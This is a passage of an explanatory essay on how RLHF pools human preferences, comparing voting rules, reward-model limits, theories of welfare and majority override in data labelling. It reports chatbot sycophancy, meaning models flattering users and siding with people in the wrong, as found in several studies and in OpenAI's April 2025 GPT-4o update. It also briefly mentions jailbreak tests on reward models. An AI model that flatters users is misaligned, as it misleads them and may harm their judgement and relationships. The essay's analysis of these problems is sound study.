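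They illustrate the difference from Borda with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda picks red although three of the five like blue best. The maximal lottery picks blue. Borda's choice depends on green, which nobody ranks first. If we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Borda also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers who want to influence a chatbot have the same incentive.

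Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat red's victory as a failure, but a utilitarian might not. The two people who put blue last may hate it, while the other three may like red almost as much as blue. Borda gives a rough indication of such differences in strength of preference because it takes account of how far down people rank an option, but the size of the difference it shows depends on which other options are on the list.

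Maximal lotteries have the better guarantee on worst-case welfare. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lotteries' distortion exactly equals the unavoidable minimum, and that Nash learning keeps this guarantee under a limit on drift, whichever pairs people compare. Nash learning still wouldn't have helped the poorer students, because a better rule can avoid wasting the information in people's choices but can't supply what those choices leave out. When choices are certain, A beats every other version by a majority, and the maximal lottery always picks it. At β = 10 it picks B, as Borda does.

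The same goes for the alternatives in *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026). The paper treats choosing a loss function as choosing a voting rule, and designs losses that approximate other rules, such as Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Some developers already apply Copeland's rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the scores, which produces a Copeland ranking. This also makes a 51 to 49 result look the same as a 99 to 1 result, and so discards the noise that might have shown how much people cared.

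### What happens outside the ideal case?

Real reward models compute scores from learned features instead of fitting each response's score independently, so a change that fits one comparison better affects many others. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Ge and co-authors showing that this can violate even unanimity, which a planner of Harsanyi's kind would always respect. When a model scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted scores may rank one response above another even though every labeller prefers the second. This happens when the features that distinguish the pair have little effect on the overall fit, so training gets that pair wrong in order to fit the other comparisons better.

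The ranking also depends on which responses are in the sample. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another opponent. In the student example, A ranks above C at β = 10. If the sample contained six near-identical versions of D instead of one, C would overtake A without anyone changing their choice between the two, because C does better than A against D. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone then has to decide what counts as close.

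More powerful reward models won't necessarily help. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three responses, each of which beats the next in a circle two-thirds of the time. A two-thirds chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of about 0.69. Three such leads add up to 2.08, but the leads around any circle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit these preferences. A crude reward model might not distinguish between the three responses, in which case the conflict wouldn't show up. A richer model captures people's preferences in more detail, but that detail also includes more of these circles. In their experiments on three data sets of human preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

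Xiao and co-authors also found in 2025 that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if only one evaluator labels each pair, which is mostly how InstructGPT's developers collected labels. This finding answers the complaint that RLHF ignores the majority, but it does not help a utilitarian when the majority prefers A.

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation, the trained system closely matched Borda, as the theory predicts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites experiments in which neural networks trained to predict election winners often behaved like Borda even when their training examples followed another rule. Neither the simulation nor these experiments tested a commercial chatbot, so the theorem is best read as describing what the training objective favours, and a real system may depart from it.

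### What more would a developer need to know?

If two responses each win half the time, the population may be indifferent, or it may consist of two equal groups with strong and opposite preferences. A developer with one anonymous comparison per person cannot tell these apart.

Recording the disagreement is a partial remedy. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of one, and tested them on Anthropic data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4 per cent, but was useless for judging helpfulness. When the researchers scored each response by the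 low end of its range, the rate fell to 13 per cent, and accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68 to 66 per cent. This shows that pooling two standards can do real damage, and that some of the conflict can be detected without anyone labelling it. But scoring by the low end is a cautious rule, closer to protecting whoever likes a response least than to adding up welfare.

A developer could learn more about people's preferences by asking better questions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, given certain assumptions about how those preferences vary. The developer could then apply any social welfare function to that mix. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

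*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes estimating each person's utilities separately and then averaging them with explicit weights. This reverses the order of the standard method, which passes each person's stakes through the S-shaped curve before averaging. If the estimates are right, the developer would choose B for the students no matter how consistent the students' choices were.

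But choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap in welfare, and β may differ between people. Suppose the poorer students choose with β = 10 and the richer ones with β = 40, perhaps because they know more about student finance. A then beats B in the pooled data by about 52 to 48. If the developer fitted each student separately but assumed β = 10 for all of them, A would still win by 320 points to 300, because the developer would record each richer student's one-point preference for A as four points. To correct this, the developer would need evidence besides the choices that the richer students were surer of their answers and did not have more at stake.

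## When does a preference stated for one task fail to show what is good for a person?

Even if a developer knew exactly how strongly each student preferred one reply to another, it would have to work out how those preferences relate to the students' welfare. A student may prefer a reply because it reads well, because she thinks it is fair to other students, because nobody has told her about a better option, or because she has learned not to expect one. In each case, her answer can be sincere and consistent but still a poor guide to how well her life will go.

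### Do people benefit from getting what they prefer?

According to the *preference-satisfaction theory* of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is the way she prefers. "Satisfaction" means only that the thing she prefers happens, not that she feels pleased about it. The theory appeals to economists because it lets each person judge what matters in her own life, and because choices are easier to observe than happiness. If it were true of whatever preferences people actually have, a developer would only need to record them accurately.

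Few philosophers defend the simple theory that satisfying any of a person's preferences makes her life go better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a probably fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Parfit's preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his own life has gone any better. Bernard Williams gave the example of a man who wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. Defenders of the theory therefore usually count only preferences about a person's own life, and only those she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Harsanyi also wanted utilitarians to add up such "true" preferences rather than the ones people reveal.

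In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are at best evidence of welfare, and that welfare does not consist in satisfying them. They are evidence only if people prefer what they believe to be better for themselves and are good judges of it. If a commuter has tried two routes to work for a year and prefers one, her preference is good evidence that it suits her. The first time she chooses a pension, her choice is much weaker evidence. Hausman doesn't need to say whether welfare is happiness, health or something else, because a competent person looking after her own interests will tend to prefer more of it.

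Hausman's conditions apply to all-things-considered preferences. Many labels don't record a preference of this kind, so a developer has to check what the person was judging before asking whether the conditions hold.

### Judging something as one of its kind

The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in *Good and Evil* (1956) that what makes a thing good depends on what kind of thing it is, which isn't true of "red". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. We couldn't discover in the same way that it is a good car. Judith Jarvis Thomson turned this into a test, which Almotahari and Hosein (2014) quote in *Is anything just plain good?* Someone can be a good tennis player, and also play chess, without being a good chess player.

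A chatbot's reply can likewise be both prose and financial advice. A labeller may be right that it is good prose, but that doesn't make it good advice, let alone good for the student who takes it. Geach adds that people who want a thing of some kind will normally choose a good one. This doesn't apply to a contractor who ranks summaries of articles she will never read, because she doesn't want a summary. Her choice shows what she thinks a good summary is like, but getting one would make no difference to her life.

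Geach and Thomson drew a much stronger conclusion, that nothing is ever simply good. If they are right, consequentialists make no sense when they tell us to produce as much good as possible. Almotahari and Hosein, who defend a similar conclusion with a new argument, describe two common objections. One is that "good" may work like "famous", which can be used both simply and relative to a kind. Muhammad Ali was simply famous, while another man may be famous only as a stamp collector. The other objection is that philosophers can invent a word for simple goodness if English lacks one. The case against naive aggregation doesn't depend on this dispute. It requires only that labellers often judge things as members of a kind, and a utilitarian can accept that while stating her theory in terms of what is good *for* people.

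Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can work well for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving a homework problem, where people can usually say how they would trade time against comfort or correctness against length. The score becomes unreliable when a developer applies it to other settings. A reward model trained to recognize which replies follow instructions provides little information about whether a lonely user should spend another evening talking to the chatbot.

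For general-purpose chatbots, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking people what a good assistant would do. They think such an assistant would be unsure what its user wants, would help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and might refuse to help her hurt someone. People's answers would still judge how good something is of its kind, so they wouldn't measure welfare either. But unlike the standard for good prose, the standard for a good assistant includes caring about the user's welfare.

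### Answering as a citizen

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you benefit when it stops, and your wish to stop it is sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her, so an economist cannot infer her welfare from her choice.

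The philosopher Mark Sagoff found a similar split among his students. Disney had planned a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many more of the students expected to visit the valley if Disney built the resort than if it stayed wild, but nearly all the students condemned the plan when he asked whether it was right. Their answers were consistent, because they first told him what they would enjoy as consumers and then what they thought the country should do. Sagoff concluded that economists should not price people's convictions about public policy as though they were tastes.

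The wording of a question can determine what kind of answer a developer gets. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are reasonable evidence about enjoyment, but some of the same people might have said no if the developer had asked whether chatbots *should* do this.

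An answer given out of commitment, such as a concern for fairness, can improve a decision but misrepresent what is good for the person who gave it. Suppose the university asks its students which version of the adviser would be best for them, and 31 of the 80 richer students choose B over A because they think it is fairer. B then wins by 51 votes to 49. B has the highest total welfare, but anyone who reads the votes as reports of self-interest will wrongly conclude that B is better for those 31 students, each of whom would be a point better off under A.

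An answer that takes other people into account can still show what is good for the person who gives it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a parent's concern for her child, which is part of what she values and not merely a means to something else. If a chatbot gives the child bad advice, the parent's life may go worse too. But of two parents who give the same answer, one could be reporting a loss to herself and the other a duty to somebody else, and the preference label would be the same for both.

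### Answers that are uninformed or short-sighted

A poorer student who has never heard of the hardship grant may choose the list of private loans because it looks like the most useful reply. She is thinking about her own welfare, but she lacks a fact that would change her mind. In other cases, a person has read everything relevant but picks the reply that pleases her now, even though it will do her some harm later. The best evidence on this second problem comes from research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter or agree too readily with their users.

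Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

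They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers two of the three, with 1,604 participants.) In two experiments, people imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel taken from the forum, and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the other, people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were after flattering replies than after disapproving ones.

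| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Whether the reply's tone was warm or mechanical made no significant difference to how participants judged the quarrel. Neither did telling them that a human or an AI had written it, although they trusted it less if they thought it came from an AI. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", so some of them had misjudged the reply they were rating. This is a reason to doubt that their ratings show what was good for them.

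A developer who trained on these quality ratings would reward replies that leave people less willing to apologise. But the experiments didn't measure whether the flattered participants were worse off. An apology may do more for the person who receives it than for the person who makes it, and in the live chats nobody had established who was to blame. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so the results combine the effects of flattery and disapproval.

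*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral comparison. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. The test measured different outcomes from those in the table, but the result suggests that disapproval may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

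The main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. Some had no chatbot, and the rest held 12 conversations with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in their emotional well-being.

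In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have known what they were choosing. If they wanted sympathy and got it, they were mistaken only if it harmed them in ways they couldn't see in a few minutes, and a three-week study with one small negative result cannot establish that.

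### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

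Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a balanced reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If clicks have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the balanced reply's combined score is 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one's is 6 + 3*w*. The balanced reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6 when *w* is 0.2, but the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8 when *w* is 0.4. The ranking flips at one third, even though both replies' scores on each signal stay the same.

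OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

This case is useful because it involves a real product and its users. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the clicks alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company had measured approval and patterns of use, not whether anyone's life went better or worse. A thumbs-up is also ambiguous, since one user may click it because an answer is correct and another because it is kind.

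### Learning to want less

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable in which a fox, unable to reach some grapes, decides that they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that a person forms, usually without noticing, because the alternatives are out of reach. He distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might. He challenged utilitarians to explain why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

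Sen often cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. They then began to demand better services.

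Ratings of a chatbot could mislead in the same way. Suppose the university uses version A for a term and asks students to rate it out of five. A richer student gives it four. A poorer student who has never had much help from any institution also gives it four, because it was polite and answered at once. The ratings are equal, but under A the richer student's welfare is 70 and the poorer student's is 5. Telling the poorer student about the grant may not change her rating if she believes that grants are not for people like her.

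Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish between preferences that change because a person has learned something and preferences that change because she has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Learning is a reason to trust the later preferences, but adaptation doesn't make them any better informed than the earlier ones, so a developer can't assume that the newest data is the most accurate.

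Chatbots may also raise people's expectations of others. In a study of 592 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. In the three-week experiment, the lower satisfaction with social life was associated with a smaller gap between how well people felt understood by their chatbot and by other people. On this interpretation, the chatbot had given people a new standard for judging their friends, who were no less understanding than before. A developer who trains a chatbot on people's current preferences may therefore help shape the preferences the developer collects next.

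### Can a developer correct for mistakes?

Economists have tried to infer what is good for people from their inconsistent choices. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012), Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant assume that a person has a stable ranking of options by welfare, and that some mental process distorts it. As a result, she appears to rank the options differently depending on details that shouldn't matter to her, such as the order in which she sees them. The economist specifies the distorting process and works out which welfare rankings could have produced all of her choices.

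One process they consider is *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose a student compares three replies, *x*, *y* and *z*, two at a time. She picks whichever of *x* and *y* comes first, but she picks either of them over *z* even when *z* comes first. Assume she takes the first reply that is good enough, or the better of the two if neither is. Then *z* cannot be good enough, or she would have picked it when it came first. If neither *x* nor *y* were good enough, their order would make no difference, and if only one were, she would always choose that one. So both must be good enough, and both are better for her than *z*. Her choices don't show whether *x* or *y* is better for her.

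The method's accuracy depends on its assumption about how a person chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who show that the same behaviour is compatible with a person who pursues her preferences imperfectly and with one who systematically acts against them. A general bias towards simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would give more weight to choices they make after longer thought. This assumption plausibly accounts for many mistakes. But if a labeller was judging prose, correcting for her mistakes only produces a more accurate judgement of the prose.

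A more direct remedy is for the university to ask students at the end of term whether they managed to pay their rent, instead of asking which reply they liked. The university would learn that many students had missed the grant, but this would take months, and other things also affect whether students can pay their rent.

Ratings collected over a longer period can still miss a problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the flattering chatbot highly for three weeks. The problem showed up in their answers to a question about the rest of their social lives, not in their answers about the chatbot.

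Memory can also mislead people. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and for 90 seconds in another, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain. If a user's rating in the moment conflicts with her rating a month later, a developer needs a reason to trust one over the other, and the later date alone isn't enough.

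Another option is to use informed preferences. A developer could explain the grant to the student and ask her to choose again. It could also have an AI system estimate what she would choose if she knew more or had thought harder, a possibility Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. The estimate would replace her answer, and she might have no practical way to check it. Information can also change what people want without showing that they were wrong. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, someone who vividly pictured what was going on inside her companions' stomachs might no longer want to eat with them, but that would not mean dinner with friends was bad for her.

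### The worry about paternalism

These corrections all give somebody else a say in which of a person's answers to believe, and whoever has that say may be wrong or have interests of their own. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that talk of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. Similarly, someone who stays in a poorly paid job may have understood her options and chosen the best one. In that case she needs better options, and correcting her preferences would not help.

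Removing flattery raises a similar worry. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users who were coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming replies and said that these helped. Others said that constant agreement had made their anxiety worse or that people were becoming addicted to it. The researchers conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. They relied on what people chose to post and did not measure whether anyone recovered, so their evidence supports caution about a blanket rule more than it supports flattery.

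Letting users choose is an obvious compromise, and OpenAI said it would offer a choice of default personalities. But if most people chose as they did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, many would switch the flattery back on. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why we pay attention to preferences. Hausman's conditions concern the value of preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, but a person can also have a right to decide about her own life even when she is a poor judge of what is good for her. If a student understands the grant, knows she qualifies and still asks for the list of loans, a chatbot can give her the list without assuming that she will be better off.

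This kind of right is less helpful to a developer who trains on pooled labels. The student has the right to turn down the grant for herself, but once her answer is in the training data, it also affects whether the chatbot mentions the grant to other students who might have wanted it.

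## How does pooling let a majority override a minority?

When students need different things from a chatbot, pooling their answers usually favours the larger group. A minority may lose the vote even though it has more at stake, as the poorer students did when version A won and as low-income applicants did in the Pell Grant story. The majority may also miss a harm that the minority notices. In other cases, the developer may never have asked the people affected. A fairer voting rule would not solve that last problem, because it can help only people whose answers are in the data.

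### Losing the vote

The Moral Machine, an online study from 2018, showed millions of people pictures of a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors then proposed turning the answers into a rule for cars by estimating how much weight each person gives to features such as the number of pedestrians killed, then averaging those weights across everyone. The car would choose the outcome that scores higher under the averaged weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how this averaging affects a minority.

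We can picture a person's weights as an arrow. Two people agree about every pair of outcomes if their arrows point the same way, and about none if they point in opposite directions. In between, the share of pairs they disagree about is the angle between the arrows divided by 180°, provided that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to lie in any direction. Feffer and colleagues give every member of the majority the arrow A and every member of the minority the arrow D. All the arrows have the same length, and the minority makes up a share α of the population, where α is less than half. Real groups aren't this uniform, but the simplification isolates the effect of averaging.

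If everyone reports honestly, the car follows the direction of the average arrow, C = (1 − α)A + αD. The minority then wins this share of the disputes:

$$\frac{\text{angle between } C \text{ and } A}{\text{angle between } D \text{ and } A}$$

Suppose the minority is 20 per cent of the population. The more it disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. If the two groups' arrows are at right angles, C lies 14° from A, so the minority wins 14/90 of the disputes, or 16 per cent. At an angle of 30° it wins almost 20 per cent, but at 150° it wins only 6 per cent. At wide angles, much of the minority's arrow points directly against the majority's. That part shortens the average arrow without turning it, and only the direction affects the car's choice.

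A utilitarian need not object to this. If the scores measured everyone's welfare on one scale, the average arrow would rank outcomes by total welfare, and a group that won fewer disputes than its share of the population would have had less to gain overall. But the model cannot represent a minority with more at stake, because every arrow has the same length. If the 20 per cent cared four times as much, and their arrows were four times as long and at right angles to the majority's, the average would lie halfway between the two groups' arrows and the minority would win half the disputes. However, anyone could then ask for a longer arrow by claiming to care more.

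People can gain by misreporting even when the length is fixed. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in the same direction as its own true arrow. In the right-angle case, the majority reports an arrow about 14.5° from its true one, on the side away from the minority's, so that the two groups' sideways pulls cancel out. The car then follows the majority's preference in every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reports are stable, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its report alone. If the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, no stable pair of reports exists. With a 40 per cent minority, stability fails once the angle reaches about 138°.

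They argue informally that the members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as each knows how large the groups are and the direction of the average. This is more plausible for a public consultation than for hired contractors, who rarely see the pooled result and have little reason to care about it.

Standard chatbot training can leave an honest minority with less influence than averaging arrows does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that split people almost evenly. Without the drift penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always produce the slightly more popular one. A response preferred by 49 per cent of people is therefore never produced, but if another two per cent switched to it, it would always be produced.

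### Harms the majority does not notice

The groups discussed so far knew what they wanted, but annotators who label offensive language often have to judge how a text affects someone else, and they may lack the experience to tell. The problem is worse when few annotators belong to the group that a post targets. If 10 per cent do, and three annotators chosen at random judge the post, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three belongs to the group and a less than 3 per cent chance that its members form a majority.

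Annotators in the majority can miss offensive speech, but they can also label harmless speech offensive. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect. An annotator who doesn't recognise the dialect may therefore flag harmless posts, and a filter trained on her labels would remove posts by the people it should protect.

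Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested whether developers lose useful information by reducing annotators' labels to a majority vote before training. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. One model learned from the majority labels. Another learned to predict each annotator's label separately, and the researchers then took a majority vote of its 18 predictions. They tested how well both models predicted the majority label, using F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching hateful posts and penalises false alarms. The model of individual annotators scored 59.5, and the model trained on majority labels scored 57.3.

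Davani and colleagues suggest that majority voting makes labels inconsistent. If one trio of annotators finds a phrase offensive and another trio doesn't, two posts containing the same phrase get opposite labels. The advantage of modelling annotators separately was less clear on Reddit posts labelled for six emotions. With all 82 annotators, it gave better results for two emotions and worse for four. With only the 53 who had labelled the most posts, it did better on four of the six. The experiment shows that developers can keep the disagreement with little loss in performance, but it measured success against the majority's labels, so it can't show that the majority missed any harm.

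Fleisig and colleagues came closer to answering that question. Their data contained more than 100,000 comments, each rated for offensiveness from 0 to 4 by five Americans. They built a system that estimates which group a comment targets and then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it, using their demographic details and answers to a short survey. Its average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Information about the annotators wouldn't have helped if the disagreement were only carelessness.

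However, the study doesn't give the rate at which targeted groups disagree with the majority. The best single predictor of a person's ratings was whether she thought toxic posts were a problem online, and race came second. Members of the same group may differ on that question, and Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group's predicted opinion as a substitute for having its members in the pool.

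People who label data often disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores of 27 per cent for a well-known data set on emotions and 46 per cent for one on hate speech, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that majority voting typically favours the outlook of white Western men. But low agreement alone doesn't show whose judgement is overridden, since vague instructions would also produce it.

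Pooling may also hide agreement. Labellers usually have to pick the better of two responses even if they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead let people accept several. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. Three people assessed each prompt, and each could mark any number of its three replies as acceptable. In 70 per cent of these 321 assessments, the person accepted more than one reply. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three people accepted two or more of the replies. A system that kept only the most popular reply would discard the others. When a prompt asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three people accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against obligations to an employer.

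The figure of 79 per cent is weak evidence that participants saw different merits in different replies. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence. Chua and colleagues also had no comparison group that had to choose a single reply, and 44 of the prompts had no outright winner, so which reply counted as discarded depended on how they broke the tie. The study is not direct evidence about minorities either, because most of the people who judged the discarded replies had accepted them. Losing a reply they found merely acceptable does people little harm on one occasion, but it matters more if the same outlook comes second every time.

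### Epistemic injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that we can wrong people specifically as knowers. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a police officer doubts a black witness because of his race. In *hermeneutical injustice*, a society lacks the concepts that a person needs to understand or explain what is happening to her. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, there was no accepted term for what he had done. She wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. Activists coined the phrase "sexual harassment" soon afterwards.

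Majority voting overrules everyone who disagrees, whoever they are, and requires no prejudice, so it doesn't fit the first idea neatly. The idea fits better when a developer treats frequent disagreement as a sign of poor work and stops hiring the people who disagree. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT partly measured agreement with the company's own researchers, so it risked excluding people for disagreeing, although it would also have caught careless people.

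Hermeneutical injustice seems the better description of some labelling tasks. If a form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", an annotator cannot record that a polite sentence repeats an old slander about her community. Adding more annotators from her community could add votes for "toxic", but the data still wouldn't show what was wrong with the sentence.

A utilitarian has a reason to fix bad labels because they lead to harm. Fricker goes further and claims that the speaker is wronged even if nothing else follows. Her claim is easier to accept when an officer disbelieves a witness face to face than when an anonymous contractor's label is outvoted two to one.

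### People who were never in the pool

Even a broad collection of feedback covers few people. PRISM, a 2024 data set, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to Chua and colleagues, while chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Gârbacea (2026) says in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that preference data mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. InstructGPT's feedback pool was less Western, but it was young. Davani and colleagues mention research in which older adults saw texts about ageing differently from crowd workers, who tend to be young.

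A small pool can miss small groups entirely, even if the developer recruits fairly. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random sample of 40 people, about the size of InstructGPT's pool, has a 45 per cent chance of containing none of its members. Some people also have good reasons not to join. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a persecuted group may be in danger if they identify themselves to label data about their persecution.

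A larger, more representative sample would include the 2 per cent who are now absent, but only in proportion to their numbers, so the majority would still outvote them. Their disagreement would at least be visible, which could help them if the developer looks for it.

Other people are missing because of how the developer defines the task. When a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant, the labeller sees the landlord's request and judges how well the reply serves it. The tenant isn't the user here, so even a perfect sample of users wouldn't include her in that role.

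### When is the majority more accurate?

The case for pooling is strongest when a question has a correct answer and people make random mistakes. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) contrasts judgements about offensive language with tasks such as marking the grammatical structure of a sentence, where annotators usually disagree because the guidelines are unclear and can resolve their disagreement through discussion. Fleisig and colleagues also accept that averaging works well for clear-cut tasks. If nearly everyone agrees on a label, the few who don't were probably not paying attention.

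The Marquis de Condorcet gave the mathematical argument in 1785, now known as the *jury theorem*. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. When each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101, 98 per cent. A developer would usually get worse labels by following a randomly chosen dissenter instead of the majority.

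Under the same formula, a larger pool is more likely to produce the wrong label when *p* is below one half, as it is when most people miss a harm. If each annotator has a 40 per cent chance of recognising an insult, the majority in a pool of 11 will recognise it 25 per cent of the time, and the majority in a pool of 101 only 2 per cent of the time.

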